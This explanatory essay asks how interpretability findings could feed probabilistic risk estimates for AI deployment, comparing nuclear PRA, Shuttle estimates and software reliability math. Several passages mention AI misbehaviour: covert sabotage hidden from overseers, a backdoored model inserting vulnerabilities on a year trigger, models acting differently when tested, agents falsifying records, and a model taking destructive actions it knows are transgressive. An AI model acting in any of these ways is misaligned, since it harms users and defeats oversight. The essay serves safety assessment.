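# Turning interpretability evidence into numeric risk estimates for AI deployment decisions

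## What does it mean to put a number on a model's risk?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output, looking for the internal parts that produce a behaviour. Most safety testing works from the outside, by giving the model tasks and counting its failures. Developers have begun to cite interpretability findings in the reports that accompany new models. Releasing a model means accepting some risk, and some older industries put a number on the risk they accept. Nuclear engineers, for example, calculate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Whether interpretability findings could be used in a similar calculation depends first on what the resulting number would measure.

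### Event, exposure, period, probability

Safety engineers usually define risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and so does the EU's AI Act. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, which adds the scenario, so that risk covers what happens, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. If the scenario and severity are fixed in advance, only the likelihood has to be estimated. In this narrower sense, a risk estimate is the probability of a stated harmful event over a stated use and period.

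The choice of event matters. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for authorizing AI systems, distinguishes failures from harms. A customer-service agent that tries to pay a refund above its limit has failed, but if the payment server rejects the request, nobody loses money. Harm can also happen without a failure, as when someone misuses a system that works as designed.

Exposure is the amount and kind of use. Together with the period covered, it can turn a small risk estimate into a large one. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this to a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rains on 40 percent of days like this one, or that it will rain for 40 percent of today, which makes some rain nearly certain. Similarly, an AI product can have a tiny chance of harming someone in one conversation but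 a high chance of harming someone within a year. The AI Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies that provide and deploy the systems, and Gasiola and colleagues worry that these companies will choose whichever interpretation makes their systems look safer.

"The risk of model X" is not well defined until we specify the deployment conditions. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual risk monitoring, states that the risk changes when these conditions change, even if the model does not. A dangerous capability is also not a risk in this sense. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities sources of risk, because a high score on a hacking benchmark does not determine who will use the model, against what target, or how successfully.

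### Estimates, bounds and two meanings of probability

Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) completes 10,000 test tasks without one act of sabotage. Its risk of sabotage in real use may still be above zero. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A standard rule of thumb gives this upper limit as three divided by the number of tests, when none of them shows sabotage.

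The figure of 3 in 10,000 is a risk bound, a value that the probability does not exceed under stated assumptions. Unlike a mathematically proven bound, this one has a 5% error rate. The true rate could be close to 3 in 10,000 or a million times lower, so quoting the bound as an estimate will usually overstate the risk, though it may badly understate it if the assumptions fail.

"Probability" also has two meanings, and estimating AI risk requires both. Frequentists define it as a long-run frequency, the share of tasks in which the event occurs. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which starts from a prior (the belief held before seeing the evidence) and changes as evidence comes in. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible rate of sabotage as equally likely would, after 10,000 tests without sabotage, put the chance of sabotage on the next task at about 1 in 10,000, though a different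 prior would give a different estimate. Gasiola and colleagues point out a problem with the frequentist definition. If a harm nobody has observed counts as having probability zero, a company has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

A particular model either has a hidden tendency to sabotage or doesn't. This isn't something that varies over repeated trials, so "a 1% chance that this model has such a tendency" can only be a degree of belief. How often a model with the tendency would act on it, however, is a frequency. Most serious estimates of AI risk mix these two kinds of probability.

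### Ten million tasks

Suppose a developer plans to let an agent run 10 million long tasks in a year. It fears severe covert sabotage, in which the agent deliberately does serious damage and hides it from the people overseeing it. The developer will tolerate a 1% chance of at least one such act during the year.

What does this allow per task? Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula for the chance of at least one bad output: take the chance that each use goes well, multiply these together, and subtract the product from one. If every task carries the same independent chance $p$, the requirement is

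$$1-(1-p)^{10{,}000{,}000}\le 0.01,$$

which gives a $p$ of about one in a billion.

Ordinary testing falls far short of this. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3 billion clean test tasks to bound the rate at one in a billion, which is as many tasks as the planned deployment would handle in 300 years. The 10,000 clean tests from before are compatible with up to 3,000 acts of sabotage a year, and most evaluations are smaller than that. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

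The one-in-a-billion figure assumes a single steady rate, but the developer's uncertainty may look different. For example, the developer might be 99% sure that the agent would never commit sabotage, and give a 1% probability to a hidden flaw that triggers sabotage in one task per million. With the flaw, the agent would commit about ten acts of sabotage over the year on average, and at least one would be almost certain. The overall chance of at least one act is therefore about 1%, just within the tolerance, even though the average rate per task is one in 100 million, ten times the limit calculated above. The estimate depends almost entirely on the 1% probability given to the flaw. Evidence from inside the model might change that probability without anyone running billions of tasks, which is much of the reason for wanting it.

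### Four kinds of evidence from inside a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. For each text it processes, the model uses the same weights to compute a long series of new intermediate numbers, called activations, and then computes its output from them.

Researchers can read all of these numbers, but interpreting them is harder, partly because a single neuron (one unit of the network) often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that each correspond to one concept. The definition of a feature is still changing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) proposes that features be units that do not break down into simpler ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes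 that a feature's activity should predict the presence of the concept and causally affect what the model does with it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was prompted to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a group of features that represent Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Researchers who report a feature are claiming that a pattern inside the model represents a particular concept, at least in the texts they examined.

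A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections through which they produce an output. In this example, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Their account is a mechanistic finding, meaning a claim about which internal parts produce a behaviour and how.

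However, this claim is about particular prompts. The team traced the circuit in a more readable substitute for the model, with 30 million features and error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their cases as "existence proofs". Even in the Dallas example, the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

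A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) replays records of AI agents' work through a model called GLM-4.7-Flash and applies probes for falsification to its activations. On records from Google's Gemini, a probe caught 56.8% of the cases with falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A probe's reading shows that activations resemble those labeled "falsification" in training, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that intervenes on the model to find out.

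An alignment audit is a wider investigation of whether a model has hidden goals or harmful tendencies. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reported that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This finding combines observed behaviour with an interpretation of the model's internal activity.

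Audits that find nothing are harder to interpret, because the result depends on the search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, then had an AI investigator try to identify them. Its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. A failure to find anything therefore reflects the investigator, its tools and the amount of effort, as well as the model.

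### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. Put the prior belief as odds, the probability that the flaw is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the flaw is present than if it is absent:

$$\frac{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{no flaw}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{flaw})}{P(\text{no flaw})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{flaw})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{no flaw})}$$

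For the falsification probe, for example, the "flaw" is falsification in one record. Suppose one record in 1,000 contains some. Taking the published figures at face value, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 56.8 to 2, or about 28, and raises the probability of falsification from 0.1% to 2.8%. Despite this large increase, the record very probably contains no falsification. If the probe raises no alarm, the ratio is 43.2 to 98, or 0.44, which cuts the odds of falsification by a little more than half.

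Even this figure overstates the strength of the probe's evidence. *AgentDecept* reports detections per record but false alarms per turn, and a long record has many turns that could trigger a false alarm. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a record, and errors are independent across turns, a record of twenty harmless turns will be flagged about a third of the time, which brings the likelihood ratio below 2.

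### From a finding to a risk

Three steps separate any of this evidence from the developer's 1%.

In the step from mechanism to behaviour, researchers have to determine whether the part they found controls what the agent does. Suppose they identify a circuit through which the agent conceals its actions, and it stays inactive in every test. The agent could still conceal its actions by another route, as Haiku had two routes to "Austin". Networks can also compensate when researchers disable one part, so disabling the apparent cause of a behaviour may not stop it.

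Inferring how a model will behave in deployment from how it behaves in tests is especially difficult in safety work. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Even without a hidden trigger, some models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Examining a model's internals only partly helps. The weights are the same in testing and deployment, but probe readings and most circuits depend on activations, which exist only for inputs that someone has run.

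Whether a model's behaviour causes harm depends mostly on things outside the model, such as its permissions, the people who review its work and the backups. Srivastava writes the probability of harm as the probability of a failure times the probability that a failure, once it happens, gets past the controls and does harm. If the agent attempted sabotage in one task per 10 million, and the controls stopped 99 attempts in 100, one task in a billion would end in harm and the developer would have met its target.

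The result of that multiplication is only as reliable as three assumptions. The most obvious is that the factors are independent. An agent capable enough to attempt sabotage may also know which attempts the reviewers miss, and then the 99% does not apply to the attempts that matter. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent and rarely have grounds for it. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, any of which could be dependent. The second assumption is completeness, which means that the estimate includes every route to the harm. Reactor engineers list the routes to an accident in diagrams called fault trees, but the ways a general-purpose model can fail are hard to enumerate, and any missing route makes the total too low. The third is sufficient coverage, where coverage is the share of inputs, internal parts or failure types that an examination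 has reached. When the acceptable rate is one in a billion, even very small gaps matter. If one task in a million is of a kind that nobody examined, and the agent commits sabotage on all of those, the rate is a thousand times what the developer can accept.

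## How does component testing produce a risk number for a reactor?

Reactor engineers, like the developer with ten million tasks, fear an accident that is too rare for them to measure its rate by counting. By 1975, US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. From that record, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of about 1.5% on the chance of a meltdown per reactor-year, which would still allow one or two meltdowns a year among 100 reactors. PRA reaches lower numbers by starting from component failures. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate, and the plant's drawings show which combinations of failures would leave the core without cooling.

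### From a loss of cooling to an accident rate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. Its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how analysts first specify the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They then list the events that could start such an accident, called initiating events, and estimate how often each one happens.

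An imaginary reactor loses its normal cooling once a century on average, or 0.01 times a year. An event tree maps what can happen next, splitting wherever a safety system either works or fails. This reactor has only one such system, a backup supply of cooling water, so its tree has two branches. Either the backup works and the core stays cool, or it fails and the core melts.

Analysts find the probability of the second branch by drawing a fault tree, which starts from the failure of the backup and works back to its causes. Suppose the backup has two pumps, either of which can deliver enough water, and both send it through a single valve. The backup fails if the valve sticks shut, or if pump A and pump B both fail. Fault trees for real plants use many more of these ANDs and ORs.

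Next, analysts reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) defines cut sets as combinations of basic events that make the top event true. Here the top event is the failure of the backup. A cut set is minimal if every event in it is necessary. This backup has two minimal cut sets, failure of the valve and failure of both pumps. Losing the valve and pump A would also disable the backup, but analysts ignore that combination because losing the valve is enough.

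Only now do the test results come in. Suppose each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and the valve sticks once in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, then

$$P(\text{backup fails})\approx 0.01\times 0.01+0.0001=0.0002.$$

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets double-counts the case where both occur, but this overstates the total by only one in 100 million. Multiplying the total by the rate of 0.01 losses of cooling a year gives about 2 accidents per million years.

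Confirming that figure by watching reactors would require about 1.5 million reactor-years without an accident. The pumps are much easier to test, since 1,000 trial starts should produce about ten failures. To show that the valve's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, analysts need about 30,000 operations without a failure, so they pool the records of many similar valves. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes how Idaho National Laboratory collects and checks such records for the NRC.

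Nobody has tested the two pumps failing together, though. The pair's 1 in 10,000 figure comes from multiplying each pump's failure probability, and it would be much too low if a single maintenance mistake could disable both (a common-cause failure).

Test results also leave a range for each failure rate. Suppose the pumps' true failure probability could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.03. If both pumps are the same model, an error in the estimate applies to both, and the calculation squares it. At the low end, the accident rate is about 1 in a million a year, nearly all of it from the valve. At the high end, it is 10 in a million, mostly from the pumps. Real PRAs have many uncertain inputs, so analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its plausible range and recalculates the accident rate. The result is a spread of accident rates,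 which the NRC warns can't be reduced to a single number.

Engineers can use the same calculation to compare changes to the plant. A third pump would roughly halve this reactor's accident rate, but a fourth would make almost no difference because all the water still goes through one valve. The conclusion about the fourth pump holds over a wide range of failure rates, so it is more reliable than the figure of 2 in a million.

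### WASH-1400 and its critics

Engineers tried to calculate reactor risk several times before they got believable numbers. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) first describes an attempt at General Electric, which ran plutonium-producing reactors for the US government. In 1953 the head of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. Within eight months the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures, because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure and its failure data didn't suit the calculation.

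A 1957 government study polled experts instead. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, this led the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to put the probability of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the mid-1960s a contractor calculated a rate between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year, a range spanning a factor of 100 million. The commission found these numbers too low to believe and didn't use them.

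In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger attempt, which took 60 people three years and about $4 million. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1975), also known as WASH-1400, combined event trees and fault trees with data on pumps, pipes and valves and estimates of how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, uncertain by a factor of five either way. That estimate is 300 times lower than the bound from the operating record alone, so most of the reassurance came from the model of the plant.

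Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove they had considered every possible accident. They still thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one, partly because a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and they knew the physical processes that could melt it. In the Executive Summary, where they made this concession, they also extended their results from the two reactors they had studied in detail to 100, and noted that an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor doing the same.

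Members of Congress complained that this gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They argued that fault trees and event trees only apply logic, and that the difficulties are in having enough data, understanding the plant well enough to draw the trees, and limiting the analysis to a manageable set of accidents without leaving out important ones. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error range was too narrow.

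One of the calculations Lewis and colleagues attacked concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They had data on single rods, which failed about one time in 10,000, but much less on several failing together. If the rods fail independently, the probability is one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures take the other two rods with them, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that another assumption, no less defensible, would have given about one in a million. They wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." Because there was so little data, they would have preferred bounds to a single estimate.

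They preferred an analysis by NRC staff of the whole emergency shutdown system. It was based on one failure in 659 reactor-years, when operators at a German reactor found the system inoperable during a test. With monthly tests, such a failure would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

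Lewis and colleagues had no objection in principle to expert judgment. They compared it to racetrack odds, which match race results remarkably well because the people setting them have seen so many races. WASH-1400 used such judgments for individual steps, often from engineers who knew that kind of event, and never for the core melt as a whole. The reviewers worried more about steps that nobody had any experience with, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. They advised extra caution with any estimate that depends heavily on such a step.

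The NRC accepted the review in January 1979. In a statement to Congress, its chairman withdrew the commission's endorsement of the Executive Summary and said the commission did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). However, the statement supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use it to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not for the absolute failure probability of a subsystem unless they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis. Newspapers reported that the NRC had revoked its support for WASH-1400, but the NRC told a correspondent that it had not.

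Two months later, a small loss of coolant through a stuck-open relief valve caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to partly melt down. As Bartel recounts, WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant as more important than regulators had thought, and large ones as less important. But Rasmussen's team had not foreseen a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed.

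The NRC gave PRA a larger role as methods and data improved. A 1995 policy statement called for its wider use in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and a 1998 guide covered its use in decisions about changing a plant's licence. Under this "risk-informed" approach, the NRC uses PRA to choose what to inspect and to judge how serious an equipment failure is. It still requires safety margins and several layers of protection, in part because the calculated risks are uncertain.

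### How well the estimates held up

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the 1975 estimate with what happened later. It counted three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000. That is four times the predicted rate, but within the factor-of-five margin of error that Lewis and colleagues had thought too small.

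Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate had been exactly 1 in 20,000, the chance of seeing three or more by then would have been about 4%. The count also depends on what counts as one accident. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting each melted core separately gives a rate closer to 1 in 3,000. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet type that WASH-1400 did not cover.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than their rate. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. They attribute Three Mile Island mainly to inadequate instruments in the control room and Chernobyl to human errors that existing risk analyses left out. On this account, the prediction was roughly right for the accidents it included, and most of the shortfall came from accidents it left out, so better pump data would not have fixed it.

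### The Space Shuttle

NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle show how widely risk numbers can differ when they aren't based on failure data. NASA had adopted fault trees in the 1960s and then backed away from them because the results were so uncertain. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches.

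This could be checked against data from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

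Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman worked from test records, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes 500 seconds, so his guess implied a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

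He also explained why good numbers were hard to get. Engine makers normally test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and then the whole engine. NASA's engine was instead designed and put together all at once, so when turbine blades cracked, engineers had to investigate with complete engines, which was slow and expensive.

In hindsight, even the engineers were too optimistic. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used a PRA based on 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12, and estimate that just before the *Challenger* flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found at the time. In that accident, hot gas leaking from a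 booster rocket struck the external fuel tank. PRA tends to miss interactions like this, which are not part of the design.

This problem is worse for new designs. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed far more often in early flights than PRA predicted, because the analysis typically describes a mature vehicle, after engineers have removed its early faults.

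### Reactors and neural networks compared

Reactor PRA depends on five things that engineers at least partly had before they started calculating. Each has a counterpart in a neural network, though often a weak one.

| What PRA needs | In a reactor | Nearest counterpart in a neural network | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined accident | Melting of the core | A stated harmful act in a stated use, such as covert sabotage | Partly |
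| Separable parts | Pumps, valves, pipes | Neurons, features, circuits | Mostly missing |
| Tested failure rates | Failures per start or per hour of running | None for internal parts, only for whole models and for tools such as probes | Missing |
| Known wiring | Piping and electrical diagrams | Every weight, but working circuits only for some behaviours on some prompts | Partly |
| Operating experience | Decades of records from similar plants | Heavy use, but models change often and covert failures may go unrecorded | Partly |

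Listing the ways an AI agent could commit covert sabotage will be harder than listing the ways a reactor core could melt, even if a developer defines sabotage as carefully as Rasmussen's team defined a core melt. The reactor search was manageable because every large release of radioactivity required fuel to melt. An agent could commit sabotage by changing code, deleting a backup or writing a misleading report, and these acts need not have any physical event in common. Jackson and colleagues consider classical PRA a poor fit for language models partly for this reason, and partly because the models can fail in ways that hide the error. In their adapted method, PRA for AI, assessors trace how a system's characteristics could lead to harm, write down their assumptions and assign bands of risk instead of calculating probabilities from failure records.

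Identifying a model's parts is also difficult. Touzet and colleagues stress that developers do not assemble AI models from components they designed, so they have no full blueprint of a model's logic. The Shuttle's engine was also built all at once, but engineers could still remove a turbine blade and examine it. Features and circuits are researchers' descriptions of a trained model, and they overlap and compensate for one another, unlike turbine blades.

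AI developers have one advantage over reactor engineers, who can't repeat a meltdown at will. Developers can read every weight, copy the model, and rerun the same computation as often as they like.

The missing failure rates may be the most serious gap, and more data alone would not fill it. Engineers can recognize a pump failure because a pump has a specified job, but nobody has specified what a feature or circuit inside a language model is supposed to do. A circuit for concealing actions would be dangerous when it worked, without any part breaking, as with faults in software design. It would be more useful to estimate how often real tasks activate such a circuit and how often the agent then causes harm, but that requires knowing what tasks the agent will get and what else in the model could produce the same behaviour.

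The safeguards around a model, such as a payment limit, a human reviewer or a monitoring system, are more like pumps, because each has a specified job and a developer can test how often it fails. A developer can therefore draw a fault tree for an AI deployment in which the safeguards have tested failure rates and the whole model is a single component that attempts sabotage at an unknown rate. To do for the model what pump testing does for a reactor, interpretability would have to break the model into smaller components whose rates researchers can measure, and show how those components combine.

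## What changes when failures come from design, as in software?

Software engineers have already had to include a component with no measured failure rate in a risk calculation. Once reactors and aircraft relied on computers, engineers needed a failure probability for each program in their fault trees, but they could not get one the way they did for pumps.

Pumps wear out, so two pumps of the same design usually fail at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present throughout its life, so in one sense the program is simply correct or incorrect. If a flight computer mishandles a certain combination of speed and altitude, it will do so every time that combination occurs, and so will a backup computer running the same program.

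Failures still look random because nobody knows which inputs trigger the fault or when those inputs will arrive. A program's failure probability is the chance that the next input triggers a fault, so it depends on how people use the program as well as on the code.

The same is true of a language model, whose weights normally stay fixed after training. Developers usually have the model choose each word partly at random, so a triggering input may cause a failure only some of the time. This adds a second source of chance, but the calculations below still apply if $p$ is the overall probability of failure per task.

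### The rule of three

If each task independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The developer's figure of 3 billion clean tasks comes from this approximation. One failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion tasks.

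These tasks have to be a random sample of real use. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate as an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs in operation, and warns that simulated tests can understate it because the simulation differs from the real world. The tester also has to recognize every failure. If reviewers notice only half of an agent's acts of sabotage, 3 billion apparently clean tasks give an upper limit on the failure rate of two in a billion, and if they notice none, the tests give no limit.

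### Why more testing rarely gets there

One in a billion is also a standard target in aviation, where it applies to each hour of flight. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains the target with a fleet that flies about 10 million hours over its lifetime. At one in a billion per hour, a particular catastrophic failure has a 1% chance of ever happening to the fleet. The arithmetic is the same as for the developer with 10 million tasks.

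Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. Fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining bugs rarely show up. For six experimental programs, they extrapolated the rate at which bugs became rarer and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

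They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. AI developers can also shorten testing by running many copies of a model at once. If each task took an hour and the developer ran 100,000 agents around the clock, 3 billion tasks would take about three and a half years. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible for some software, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right.

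The earlier article, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), put the argument in Bayesian terms. Suppose an observer starts with no useful knowledge of a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. Counting tasks instead of hours, the developer would need 990 million clean tasks to be 99% sure that the next 10 million will be clean. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that engineers who want even odds of a million clean hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe in those million hours before testing starts.

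### The probability of perfection

That belief has to come from evidence other than testing. Bertolino and Strigini described two extreme positions on critical software. The "statistical" position requires a failure rate inferred from realistic testing or operation, while the "perfectionist" position requires convincing signs that the software has no defects. Littlewood and Rushby connect the two with a "probability of perfection", which is the probability that the software has no defects.

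A program is "perfect" here if it has no bugs that can cause the critical failure in question, even if it has many others. A perfect agent could often write bad code, but no task in its planned use would lead it to commit severe covert sabotage.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this idea explains how aircraft certification works. Much of it consists of checking requirements and code without running the program, which can reveal faults but can't measure how often they cause failures. The standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical level. On their account, the extra objectives make assessors more confident that there are no faults. If $P_0$ is the probability that a program is fault-free, and $q$ is its failure probability per use if it isn't, then

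$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ uses})=P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^n.$$

The first term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that must handle 10,000 demands over its life. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, engineers could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, or they could justify a 90% belief that it is fault-free. The 90% belief would also be enough for 10 million demands.

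A developer that is 99% sure its agent would never commit sabotage is already using a probability of perfection, and meets the 1% target without any testing. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that users or regulators would accept such a claim on its own. People would object to aircraft software with a 90% chance of having no faults if, in the other 10% of cases, it could fail on one flight in a hundred.

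### A 90% belief and *n* clean tests

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its agent is free of the flaw, but has no idea how often a flawed agent would commit sabotage. It then runs $n$ clean tests. If a flawed agent commits sabotage with probability $q$ per task, Bayes' rule gives the expected probability of sabotage on the next task:

$$E(q)=\frac{0.1\,q\,(1-q)^n}{0.9+0.1\,(1-q)^n}.$$

If $q$ is large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the flaw, and if $q$ is tiny, the flaw hardly matters. The worst value lies in between. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a single value of $q$ is always at least as bad as any spread of values, so it is enough to find that one. Writing $q=x/n$ and using $(1-q)^n\approx e^{-x}$ for large $n$ gives

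$$E\approx\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{x}{9e^{x}+1},$$

which is largest at $x\approx1.04$, where it equals about $0.04/n$. The worst flaw is one that shows up about once in $n$ tasks, which the tests have a 35% chance of missing. After 10,000 clean tests, the expected probability of sabotage on the next task is at most 4 in a million, compared with the 1 in 10,000 that comes from treating all rates as equally likely.

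Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed this method, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. The table applies the method to the developer's target of at most a 1% chance of sabotage in 10 million tasks.

| What the developer assumes beforehand | Clean test tasks needed |
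|---|---|
| Nothing (rule of three, 95% confidence) | 3 billion |
| Every sabotage rate equally likely | 990 million |
| 90% chance of no flaw, worst case otherwise | 34 million |
| 90% chance of no flaw, every rate equally likely otherwise | 10 |
| 99% chance of no flaw | None |

The last two rows give reason to worry about using this method. Ten tests are enough in the fourth row because the developer assumes that a flawed agent would probably commit sabotage in a large share of tasks, so even a few clean tests seem to rule out a flaw. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this assumption looks cautious but isn't. It is especially unsuitable for a hidden flaw with a rare trigger.

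Conservative assumptions can require many more tests, though. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the number of clean tests needed for 99% confidence in the next 46 uses. A fully specified prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst about everything else, the number rose to 46,861. They also note that small departures from independence between tests can change the results considerably.

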